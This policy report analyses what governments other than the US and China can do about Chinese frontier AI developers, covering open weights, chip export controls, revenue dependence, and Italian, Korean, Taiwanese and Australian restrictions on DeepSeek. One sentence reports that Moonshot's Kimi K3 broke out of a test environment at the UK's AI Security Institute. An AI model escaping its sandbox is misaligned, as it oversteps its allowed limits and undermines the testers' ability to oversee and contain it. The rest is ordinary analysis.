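# What middle powers can do about Chinese frontier AI developers

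## The Chinese developers, the middle powers and what counts as an effect

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading general-purpose AI models, which write, code, answer questions and carry out tasks across many fields. Other governments have to deal with these models but have little authority over the companies that make them. Some have tried to influence the Chinese companies by restricting apps, applying their own AI laws, controlling sales of chipmaking machines, screening research partnerships, and inviting Chinese officials and scientists to safety talks. People who study these efforts disagree about how much any of them can affect the models themselves.

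### Six developers and their weights

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the best available capability. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of them have published the weights of at least some models. Weights are the numerical parameters, learned in training, that determine a model's output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the Chinese companies, calls a model open-weight when its weights are free to download, use and modify. The usual alternative is paid access through an API, which lets other software send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

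DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, took no outside money until 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share himself, and that the top backers were the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL. By October, Mint's *DeepSeek raises $15 billion to challenge Anthropic, OpenAI* put the latest round at about 100 billion yuan, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* found that the investors included powerful state-backed institutions. DeepSeek offers its models through a website and an API, and publishes weights.

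Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models in-house, alongside its own AI chips. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. But Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, and promised smaller versions of the series instead.

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* put its valuation at about $50 billion. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) also lists the telecoms operator China Mobile as an investor. It reports talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi on their clouds and sharing the revenue. Kimi K3, released in July, is an open-weight model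 with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, and MiniMax are publicly traded. Z.ai makes the GLM models and released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August. MiniMax sells chat and video-generation apps. In October, a Chinese state-media account announced that MiniMax and DeepSeek had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also sells the Doubao chatbot. Mint groups ByteDance with Alibaba among firms whose cheap AI services are "typically open-sourced", but that loose description doesn't establish whether ByteDance open-sources its strongest models. Tencent invests in its rivals and also trains its own models.

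A company can change its policy on publishing weights from one model to the next. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes rules that DeepSeek published on 3 December. The company will sort each new model by its abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biological risk. It can release a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model after the ordinary safety tests. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model also needs further risk analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. A model level with the overall frontier needs, in addition, evidence of a sufficient margin of safety. The Chinese government also has doubts about open weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping's July speech on AI called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster concludes that China has yet to decide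 how to balance the two.

A foreign government can order a website or an app store to cut off a service that runs a model through an API. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, however, they can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can no longer supervise its use. DeepSeek's policy acknowledges that the safeguards on its servers do not cover downloaded copies. Chinese officials make a similar distinction between APIs and downloads. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that export rules Beijing proposed in October for 23 AI-related technologies would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, but would bring the transfer of a covered model, or its installation on servers abroad, under closer oversight.

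### What a frontier model needs

Building and running an AI model takes accelerators, memory, electricity, people, data and money. Training is the long and expensive computation that makes the model from data, and inference is running the finished model each time a user sends a request. Both use AI accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of calculation, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. High-bandwidth memory, stacked in layers beside the accelerator, supplies data fast enough that the accelerator doesn't sit idle.

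Chips and memory are the inputs that pass most visibly through third countries. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the industry with lithography systems (the machines that print circuits on silicon), optics, measuring equipment, wafers, materials and high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's most advanced designs.

Chinese developers can also use accelerators that never enter China. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in late November 2026, Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. It had reportedly agreed to a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and then scrapped it, and it has been looking for more capacity in Europe. Training a model in a rented data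 centre uses the host country's electricity.

The other ingredients, which are talent, data and money, come mostly from China and the United States. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Meta and Google, though universities in many other countries also train and collaborate with Chinese researchers. Some of the data comes from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. The money is largely Chinese, though foreign customers bring in some revenue and Deutsche Bank is one of the banks preparing Moonshot's Hong Kong listing.

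Governments act on this supply mainly through export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a given country or user. The United States has required licences for shipments of the H100 to China since 2022. A foreign direct product rule extends such controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Brookings notes that these rules cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad, so a European or Japanese manufacturer may need American permission for a sale that its own government would allow. Since 19 November 2026, another American rule has required licences for renting Chinese companies more than roughly the equivalent of 750 H100s in data centres outside the United States.

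### Who counts as a middle power

In this report, a middle power is a state or group of states other than the United States and China with enough market, technology or diplomatic standing to affect AI developers. Scholars of international relations disagree about the term, and have classed states by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or how governments describe themselves. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) uses the G20 minus the United States and China as a shorthand. This fits the subject poorly because it includes Russia and leaves out Taiwan, Singapore and, as an individual member, the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML.

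*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the group by its position in the AI economy. An AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or regulation gives it some say in how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. The paper's threshold for a frontier developer, taken from Californian law, is 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though outside estimates put the computing power they use below that threshold.

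Under either definition, a middle power need not be an ordinary nation state. The EU qualifies because it legislates for a common market and has written specific duties for general-purpose models. Taiwan makes and enforces its own AI rules, and Schwab and colleagues find that its semiconductor industry has the largest market value of any in their sample. They use the word "jurisdiction" to avoid implying anything about Taiwan's political status. Singapore is small, but it is part of the regional trade in chips and data-centre capacity. The new American rule requires a licence to ship advanced accelerators to destinations including Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

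### Four levels of effect

When a measure works, it may still reach only a short way. Four levels help to keep claims about success apart:

1. Access in one country. By early 2025 Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked or banned the DeepSeek app on government devices, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. The model stayed the same, and so did access elsewhere.
2. Treatment of that country's users. A developer might give European customers full risk documentation and everyone else the legal minimum, with an identical model underneath. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Christoph that expects this response to the EU's AI Act, because a second set of documents costs little once the model exists.
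3. The product worldwide. If a rule requires changes to the model itself, selling one adjusted version everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining several. Iradukunda argued in 2025, again as Schwab and colleagues report, that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models works in this way for the companies that sign it.
4. The training and release of frontier models. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, which would push Kimi K4 to around the middle of 2027.

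The examples at levels 2 and 3 are predictions about how firms would respond to European law. The example at level 4 is also a prediction, from one anonymous source, and the US government made the decision behind it.

A higher level is not always a better result. A ministry that wants to keep its officials' data off Chinese servers can fully achieve that at level 1. Delaying a model, which counts as level 4, does not make the model any safer and may speed up the move to Chinese chips. The levels measure how far a measure reaches, and whether it was worth taking depends on the government's aim.

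### Three questions to ask of every measure

To count as an effect, a change should be something an outsider could check, such as a setting, a contract, a release date or a set of weights that stayed private. Announcements and forecasts count for less. For example, Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November and had not appeared when Reuters reported on it, so that delay has been observed, while the wait for Kimi K4 is only expected.

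Usually the hardest of the three questions is whether the change would have happened anyway. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities in the autumn of 2026. The strongest cause looks like the October proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, since it threatened the companies' business directly. British testing may also have contributed, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had earlier broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute and researchers had said that it lacked cyber controls. But American developers had been restricting their own most capable cyber systems for months, and in October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek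 model against organisations in 14 countries. The timing alone cannot show how much each of these contributed. It is also hard to tell how much the new chip rule delayed GLM-5.5, because one source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, which were already slowing Z.ai's work before the rule took effect.

The middle power may have made the decision on its own or under US pressure. Brookings describes ways Washington can apply pressure, such as conditions on licences for advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, and the security relationships that allies rely on. It also discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, about Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. Under the draft, signatories may not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's.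 Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

Sometimes the middle power has almost no part in the decision. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and those four governments did not have to act. Whether a middle power made the decision itself affects how long a measure is likely to last. Washington imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and later reversed it. An ally that had tightened its own rules only to match Washington's would then have had little reason to keep them.

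### Two starting views

Many people in AI policy think that only Washington and Beijing matter, at least for what happens inside the leading models. In his AI Frontiers essay, Anton Leicht calls this the conventional wisdom and accepts a good part of it. He agrees that policy has the most leverage where developers train their models, and that middle powers don't control the computing power, weights or APIs on which their own plans depend. He still thinks they have some influence, mostly over how AI affects people's lives once it arrives. In later work, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, he is more pessimistic about regulation from outside. He argues that repeated delays have weakened the EU's AI Act, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that foreign rules on technology attract more notice than they once did. He thinks middle powers should concentrate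 on how companies deploy AI. Part of his case concerns the American government's refusal to be bound by international instruments, which has no direct bearing on DeepSeek or Moonshot. But the events of autumn 2026 fit the view, since the clearest pressures on Chinese developers came from Washington and Beijing.

Others answer that markets and supply chains give more countries influence. Brookings says that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, and that the American industry and its European, Japanese and Korean suppliers depend on each other. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four ways for middle powers to gain more control, one of which is to specialise in one part of the AI supply chain. This argument also needs some adjustment before it applies to China, because the dependence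 Brookings describes is mainly that of American industry. Brookings also advises against using that dependence to apply pressure.

Schwab and colleagues think the published evidence is not yet enough to answer the sceptics. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in their sample legally requires a model's developer to have it evaluated. A sceptic can read this as weakness, but it also means that most of these governments have not yet tried the stronger forms of regulation, so the absence of results is little evidence of what such rules could do.

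Much of the disagreement depends on facts that differ from one measure to another. For regulation, the question is whether a company can comply by producing a second set of documents or must change the model. For chips and machines, it is how soon Chinese suppliers can replace what foreigners withhold. Moonshot plans to ask domestic chipmakers about using their processors for training, but the person familiar with its operations said that capacity in China could not make up for the loss of its overseas computing power.

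## How much Chinese developers depend on foreign users and revenue

A threat to close a market can influence a developer only if it values the users or revenue it would lose. A country's share of the developer's revenue is the first thing to check. Its share of users can be very different, because most people who use Chinese models pay nothing to the companies that trained them. Where revenue doesn't cover the cost of research, investors or a parent company must make up the difference, and they may continue to do so after a foreign market closes. MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, publish accounts that include some of this information. For the other developers, the available figures are mostly outside estimates.

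### What MiniMax and Z.ai disclose

MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad. Its unaudited *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, of which $70.8 million, or 60.8 percent, came from outside mainland China. The foreign share was 71.8 percent a year earlier. It fell because domestic sales grew more than fivefold while foreign sales roughly tripled.

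MiniMax says its products reach more than 230 countries and regions, but its accounts divide revenue only into "Chinese mainland" and "Rest of the World". A ministry in Seoul or Brussels therefore can't look up how much of the company's income it could affect.

Consumer products, such as the Hailuo video generator, brought in $42.6 million, or about 37 percent of revenue, down from about 70 percent a year earlier. Services for businesses and developers brought in the other $73.9 million. Removing an app from a country's app stores therefore affects a shrinking share of revenue.

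Z.ai's dependence on foreign revenue is harder to determine. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million), five times the figure for the same period of 2025, but breaks it down only by type of service, not by region. The latest figures for the foreign share are from 2025. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts international sales at 9.8 percent of Z.ai's revenue that year, against 73 percent for MiniMax. The closest to a regional breakdown is in China Daily's *AI prowess redefining business niches*, which reports that Z.ai made 11.6 percent of its revenue overseas in the first half of 2025. Southeast Asia accounted for about 17.9 million yuan ($2.5 million), roughly four-fifths of the overseas total.

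Z.ai has largely moved away from the business those percentages describe. In the first half of 2025, it made 85 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. A year later, 86.5 percent came from its online platform and API, which foreign customers can buy as easily as Chinese ones. The foreign share of revenue has probably risen since, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

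### Estimates for six developers

Rhodium Group published estimates of Chinese AI firms' revenue on 17 September 2026, in a report by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright. Epoch AI followed on 6 October with a report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives that report's main finding, that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Rhodium figures below come from Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) and 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The Epoch figures come from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a detailed summary on a Chinese financial news site.

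| Developer | Rhodium, annualised revenue | Epoch, annualised revenue | Latest foreign share in the sources above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0bn | $4.0bn | none |
| Alibaba | $2.4bn | $2.4bn | none |
| Z.ai | $1.6bn | $1.8bn | 9.8% (2025) |
| Moonshot | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | none |
| MiniMax | $0.8bn | $0.8bn | 60.8% (first half of 2026) |
| DeepSeek | $0.5bn | $1.0bn | none |

Rhodium's total is $10.7 billion because it also counts Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video model. Epoch's six add up to about $11 billion. Both groups compare these totals with roughly $105 billion for the two American companies.

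Epoch and Rhodium differ widely on DeepSeek, which publishes no accounts. Epoch's estimate is twice Rhodium's. Rhodium's data run from March to August and Epoch's run to September, so growth may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The gap for Z.ai is easier to explain. Exame notes that Z.ai gave investors the newer figure of $1.8 billion on 16 September, the day before Rhodium published.

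Annualised revenue can also be far higher than what a fast-growing company has actually earned. Rhodium calculates it by multiplying a company's latest month of revenue by twelve, and acknowledges the method's limits, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. The August figure is equivalent to about $133 million in one month, nearly as much as Z.ai reported for the whole first half.

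For ByteDance and Alibaba, the estimates mainly cover revenue from selling access to models. Alibaba reports a broader category of AI-related products, which brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter alone. Neither company's foreign share is clear, but ByteDance's model business looks mostly Chinese. 张 cites the market researcher IDC, which found that ByteDance's cloud arm handled 49.5 percent of the language-model traffic on China's public clouds in 2025.

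Moonshot has grown quickly from a small base. Trivium China's *Chinese AI labs see fast growth, still far behind US* (2026) relayed a report that the company earned more in February 2026, after launching Kimi K2.5, than in all of 2025. A prospectus for its planned Hong Kong listing may show where its customers are. Until then, the safest way to judge Moonshot or DeepSeek is to assume that all of its revenue comes from abroad and see whether the conclusion changes.

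### Many users, little income

Foreign markets look more important when measured by users than by revenue. The data company QuestMobile counts about 380 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao, 170 million for Alibaba's Tongyi and 130 million for DeepSeek. Few of these users pay. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's consumer products averaged 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million paid. The gross margin on that business, meaning the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was 4.7 percent. Users who pay nothing still use the company's computing power. The actions Italy and Korea took against DeepSeek's free app, described in the next section, threatened the company's reach more than its income.

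Open weights widen the gap between use and revenue, because other companies can usually sell access to an open-weight model without paying its developer. The effect is easiest to see on OpenRouter, an American marketplace where programmers can reach many companies' models through one interface, because it publishes its traffic. It measures that traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. According to Exame, Chinese models handled 46.4 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and American models 35.7 percent. Yet Anthropic received more than half of the spending on the site with 14.8 percent of the tokens.

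Price is part of the explanation. A task costs between $0.04 and $0.50 on a Chinese model and between $2 and $4 on Anthropic's Claude, according to a Rhodium comparison reported in Expansión, which uses data from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The rest is competition from other hosts. Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter on 26 August at half price and released the weights at the same time. Other companies were selling the model within hours. There were 12 after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In the Epoch analysis that 张 summarises, Z.ai's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days. Z.ai's daily token count fell by 70 percent, while total use of the model grew by 17 percent.

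Epoch also estimates that about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek. This figure can't apply to all of DeepSeek's revenue. If DeepSeek's $1 billion in revenue were 8 percent of customer spending, customers would be spending $12.5 billion a year on its models, more than Epoch's estimate for all six developers together. The figure more likely describes spending by buyers who choose among competing hosts, as on OpenRouter. For those buyers, the lesson is the same as with GLM-5.3-Flash.

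Much of the remaining money goes to American companies. Fireworks AI, a Californian firm that runs Chinese open-weight models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to an investor interviewed in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). That would put it level with Moonshot, though some of its income may come from other models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that, among customers of the payments company Ramp that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that host open models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July.

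A country's companies can therefore rely heavily on Chinese models even if their developers earn almost nothing there. If the government restricted those models, the country's own companies and their hosting providers would bear the first losses.

The developers are trying to recover some of this income. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot is negotiating with American cloud companies for up to 30 percent of what they make from hosting K3. Z.ai has reportedly agreed to share revenue with Amazon, which added GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service in October. Epoch doubts that such licences are easy to enforce. American copyright law generally requires a human author, which leaves the legal status of weights uncertain, and downloaded copies are hard to trace.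 Moonshot's licence also exempts companies that use the model only internally. But if the agreements hold, a customer in Germany or Japan who uses K3 through an American cloud will contribute to Moonshot's income.

### What one country's custom is worth

Sales pay for little of the research at either listed company, MiniMax or Z.ai. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax made a gross profit of $20.8 million and spent $296.9 million on research and development. It lost $358.0 million and covered its cash needs mainly by raising finance. Z.ai made a gross profit of 252 million yuan, spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and lost 2.07 billion yuan.

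A country that supplies 5 percent of MiniMax's $70.8 million in half-year foreign revenue would account for about $3.5 million. That equals 1 percent of MiniMax's loss for the period, or 1.2 percent of its adjusted loss of $293.0 million, which excludes share-based pay and some changes in the value of financial instruments.

The immediate damage would be even smaller than this suggests, because MiniMax would also stop paying to serve those customers. At its overall gross margin of 17.9 percent, $3.5 million of sales leaves only about $0.6 million towards research and other costs. Losing that amount would increase the half-year loss by less than 0.2 percent.

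MiniMax also raised about $2.1 billion from investors in July 2026. It sold new shares for HK$9.54 billion and issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The total is more than 500 times the example country's $3.5 million.

At Rhodium's newer figure of $800 million in annualised revenue, and with an unchanged foreign share, MiniMax would earn somewhat more from the same country, about $12 million per half-year. If countries that together supplied half of MiniMax's foreign sales all closed their markets, the company would lose $35 million per half-year at the revenue rate in its accounts, or $122 million at the newer rate. The larger loss would be noticeable, but the money MiniMax raised in July could alone cover it for more than eight years.

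The same comparison gives similar results for other developers. If all of Moonshot's $1 billion in revenue came from abroad, a country that supplied 5 percent of it would account for $50 million a year. Moonshot hopes to raise about $3 billion from its listing. Under the same extreme assumption, and using Epoch's higher estimate of DeepSeek's revenue, such a country would also account for $50 million a year at DeepSeek, whose latest funding round was about $15 billion. Z.ai raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) in July, enough to pay for more than six years of research at its first-half spending rate.

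Most of this capital is recent. Rhodium found that Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) through share listings and private funding in the first eight months of 2026. In all of 2025, they raised around 9 billion yuan from private investors. 凤凰网 reports that about a quarter of direct investment in China's AI industry in 2026 came from state funds and related institutions. These investors may care less about losing a foreign market than commercial investors would.

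Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on their other businesses for funding, but that source has limits too. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, meaning the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Why foreign markets may matter more than the cash

These comparisons are between a country's purchases and cash the developers already hold. Investors supplied that cash because they expect much higher revenue later, including from foreign sales.

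At the HK$268 price of its July share sale, MiniMax was worth about $12 billion. A country that provides 5 percent of its foreign revenue provides 3 percent of its total revenue. If investors valued every dollar of revenue equally, losing that country would cut the company's value by around $365 million, about a hundred times the sales lost in the half-year and slightly more than MiniMax's entire loss for the period. The assumption is crude, and many technology shares fall 3 percent in an ordinary week. But a company that pays for research by selling shares has reason to care about their price, and one country's ban might lead investors to expect others.

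Some Chinese developers' valuations are so high relative to their revenue that bad news could easily lower them. Rhodium puts Moonshot's valuation at 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek's at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. (With Epoch's revenue estimate, DeepSeek's multiple would be nearer 80.) Wright told CNBC that Chinese developers will depend heavily on a favourable stock market, which has historically been hard to count on in China. If the market falls, foreign revenue will matter more than it did in 2026.

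The home market has also been a poor place to earn money. In January 2026, *The Economist* called revenue from Chinese consumers negligible and Chinese companies notoriously stingy buyers in *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* A developer in *The realities of AI start-ups in 2025*, a translated account of the Chinese industry, said the general advice was to "launch products overseas". Kling was earning more than 70 percent of its revenue overseas at that time. MiniMax's newer accounts weaken this argument, since its sales grew faster in mainland China than abroad.

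Foreign programmers also serve as testers for the developers. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai put it on OpenRouter and the coding service OpenCode under the name Ox-Alpha. The model processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Z.ai told its shareholders that wide distribution of open models is "a prerequisite" for feedback from real tasks, which it uses to improve later models. Z.ai has an interest in describing its free releases this way, and a company learns much less from traffic on somebody else's servers. Chinese developers also have domestic sources of feedback. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that cheap open models spread through China's factories, logistics networks and robots, and that this use generates real-world data.

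If Chinese developers shifted towards closed models, their income would depend more on how much those models are used. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* says Alibaba and Z.ai kept some models closed because they needed revenue. The trend is uneven, since Z.ai went back to open weights with GLM-5.3. Foreign customers have to buy access to a closed model from its developer or a cloud company the developer has licensed, so a government that restricts the service takes away income as well as users.

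Foreign rules may affect Chinese developers more through business customers than through bans. Gu Zhaoqin, a Chinese lawyer, told Yicai Global that data compliance is a major obstacle to expansion abroad. A company that wants to sell to banks or hospitals has to satisfy their regulators first. A rule's force depends on the size of the market behind it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that no single Western market can match the pull of China's protected home market, and that only a coalition could. A country that accounts for 5 percent of MiniMax's foreign sales can put 3 percent of the company's revenue at risk, while a coalition that accounts for half of those sales could threaten 30 percent.

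## Restricting a Chinese AI app: Italy, Korea, Taiwan and Australia

Most of the governments that restricted DeepSeek's free chatbot in early 2025 wanted to keep officials' documents or citizens' personal data off servers in China, not to cut the company's revenue. DeepSeek released the app worldwide on 15 January, and by 6 February Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had all restricted it in some way.

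*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces what regulators asked of the company over the following year and how it responded. The regulators' measures rest on different powers and differ in what they leave available, though news coverage often calls them all bans.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Who must comply | What stays available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device ban (Australia, Taiwan, Korean ministries) | The government's authority over its own systems and staff | Government bodies | The app and website, for everyone else |
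| Data-protection order (Italy) | Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The two DeepSeek companies | The website in practice, and downloaded weights |
| Negotiated suspension (Korea) | A regulator's recommendation during an inspection under the Personal Information Protection Act | DeepSeek, by its own agreement | The service for existing users, and downloaded weights |

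### Device bans

A government can keep a product off its own computers without showing that the maker has broken any law. The head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed central government bodies to find and remove every DeepSeek product, app and web service on their systems and to prevent anyone from installing or opening one again. Christakis and Raj date the directive to 25 February, but on 6 February Lim (2025) had already reported the ban in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*. The minister, Tony Burke, said Australia's intelligence service had found an unacceptable risk.

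Taiwan banned its government departments from using DeepSeek in the same week. According to a list of national measures carried by Newsmax, officials there worried about censorship in the chatbot's answers and about data ending up in China. In Korea, the ministries of the interior, foreign affairs, defence and industry blocked access to DeepSeek on their networks. On 9 February the country's intelligence service accused DeepSeek of collecting too much personal information, including the rhythm of users' typing.

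These measures reach only level 1, access in one country, and affect only a small group of people there. But they do what the governments wanted and don't depend on DeepSeek's cooperation. Some large companies also voluntarily restricted DeepSeek at work, including the telecoms operators Telstra, Optus and TPG in Australia, and Samsung and LG in Korea. The Czech government went further when its cybersecurity agency issued a formal warning, which legally obliges operators of critical infrastructure to assess the risk and take countermeasures.

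A device ban can miss other suppliers' software that uses a DeepSeek model in the background. AFP's *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (October 2026) reported a ban on DeepSeek in American civilian agencies that also covers third-party tools built with it.

### Italy's order and the website that stayed open

The Italian case began when the consumer organisation Altroconsumo told Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, that DeepSeek was seriously breaching the GDPR, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent questions to the two companies behind the chatbot, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek. It asked what personal data they collected, from where and on what legal basis, what information they used to train the model, and whether they stored the data in China. The companies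 had 20 days to answer.

The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their activities, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). Officials checked on 30 January and found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of a cyberattack, but existing users could log in as usual.

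The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, and the Garante concluded that DeepSeek plainly did so. It found that DeepSeek had breached the regulation by publishing a privacy policy that was only in English and vague about the legal grounds for using people's data, having no representative in the EU, and storing data in China without the required safeguards. That same day the Garante ordered a "definitive limitation" on processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. If the companies disobey, they face administrative fines and a criminal penalty under Italian law.

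The order may be less final than the word "definitive" suggests. D'Ottavio reads the order as lasting until DeepSeek has fixed the problems, and the Garante left any further decision until the end of a full investigation. Christakis and Raj report that the ban was still in force at the end of January 2026.

The order itself appears to have changed little. DeepSeek had withdrawn the app before the Garante issued the order, apparently in response to the Garante's questions. The order may have discouraged the company from bringing the app back. But the Garante wanted to stop the processing of Italian users' data, and the website evidently continued to serve them. In December 2025, another Italian regulator described the website as accessible from Italy, and its officials had put questions to the chatbot on 10 December and kept the answers. The app's absence is a partial level 1 result.

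### A second Italian case, on false answers

The other regulator was Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law. On 2 April 2025 it opened a case about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models present as fact. DeepSeek's only general warning was a line in English describing the output as "for reference only". The AGCM suspected that this left Italian consumers badly informed.

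This time DeepSeek engaged. As the AGCM (2025) recounts in its decision, the company asked for access to the case file in August, proposed remedies on 15 September, attended a hearing the next day and then expanded its offer twice. The cover letter of DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni*, the form that sets out its commitments, includes a link to the law firm Fieldfisher, so it apparently had outside counsel by then. On 16 December the AGCM accepted the offer, made it binding for an unlimited period and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek promised four things:

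- a permanent notice in Italian, below the chat box and on the registration page, telling users always to check the answers
- a further warning inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
- a full Italian translation of its terms of use, shown by default to visitors with Italian internet addresses
- changes to the models themselves to reduce the number of hallucinations.

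The company had 90 days to carry this out. If it fails, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated failures it can suspend its business for up to 30 days. In April 2026, the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) confirmed that the permanent Italian warnings were in place. Anyone can check a warning on a website, so this is a solid result at level 2, the treatment of one country's users, though it required little of DeepSeek.

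Italy's Garante has forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data, yet the AGCM has made binding a set of commitments about how DeepSeek will serve them. Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, also claimed jurisdiction, arguing that DeepSeek works much like a search engine and therefore falls under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AGCM disagreed and went ahead with its case. These overlapping claims could leave a company with few lawyers unsure which authority it had to satisfy.

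### Korea's negotiated suspension

Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also wrote to DeepSeek in late January 2025, by email because the company had no representative in the country. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had failed to take Korean privacy law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it removed its app from Korean app stores on the commission's recommendation, though people who had already installed it could keep using it. By the end of February DeepSeek had appointed a local representative.

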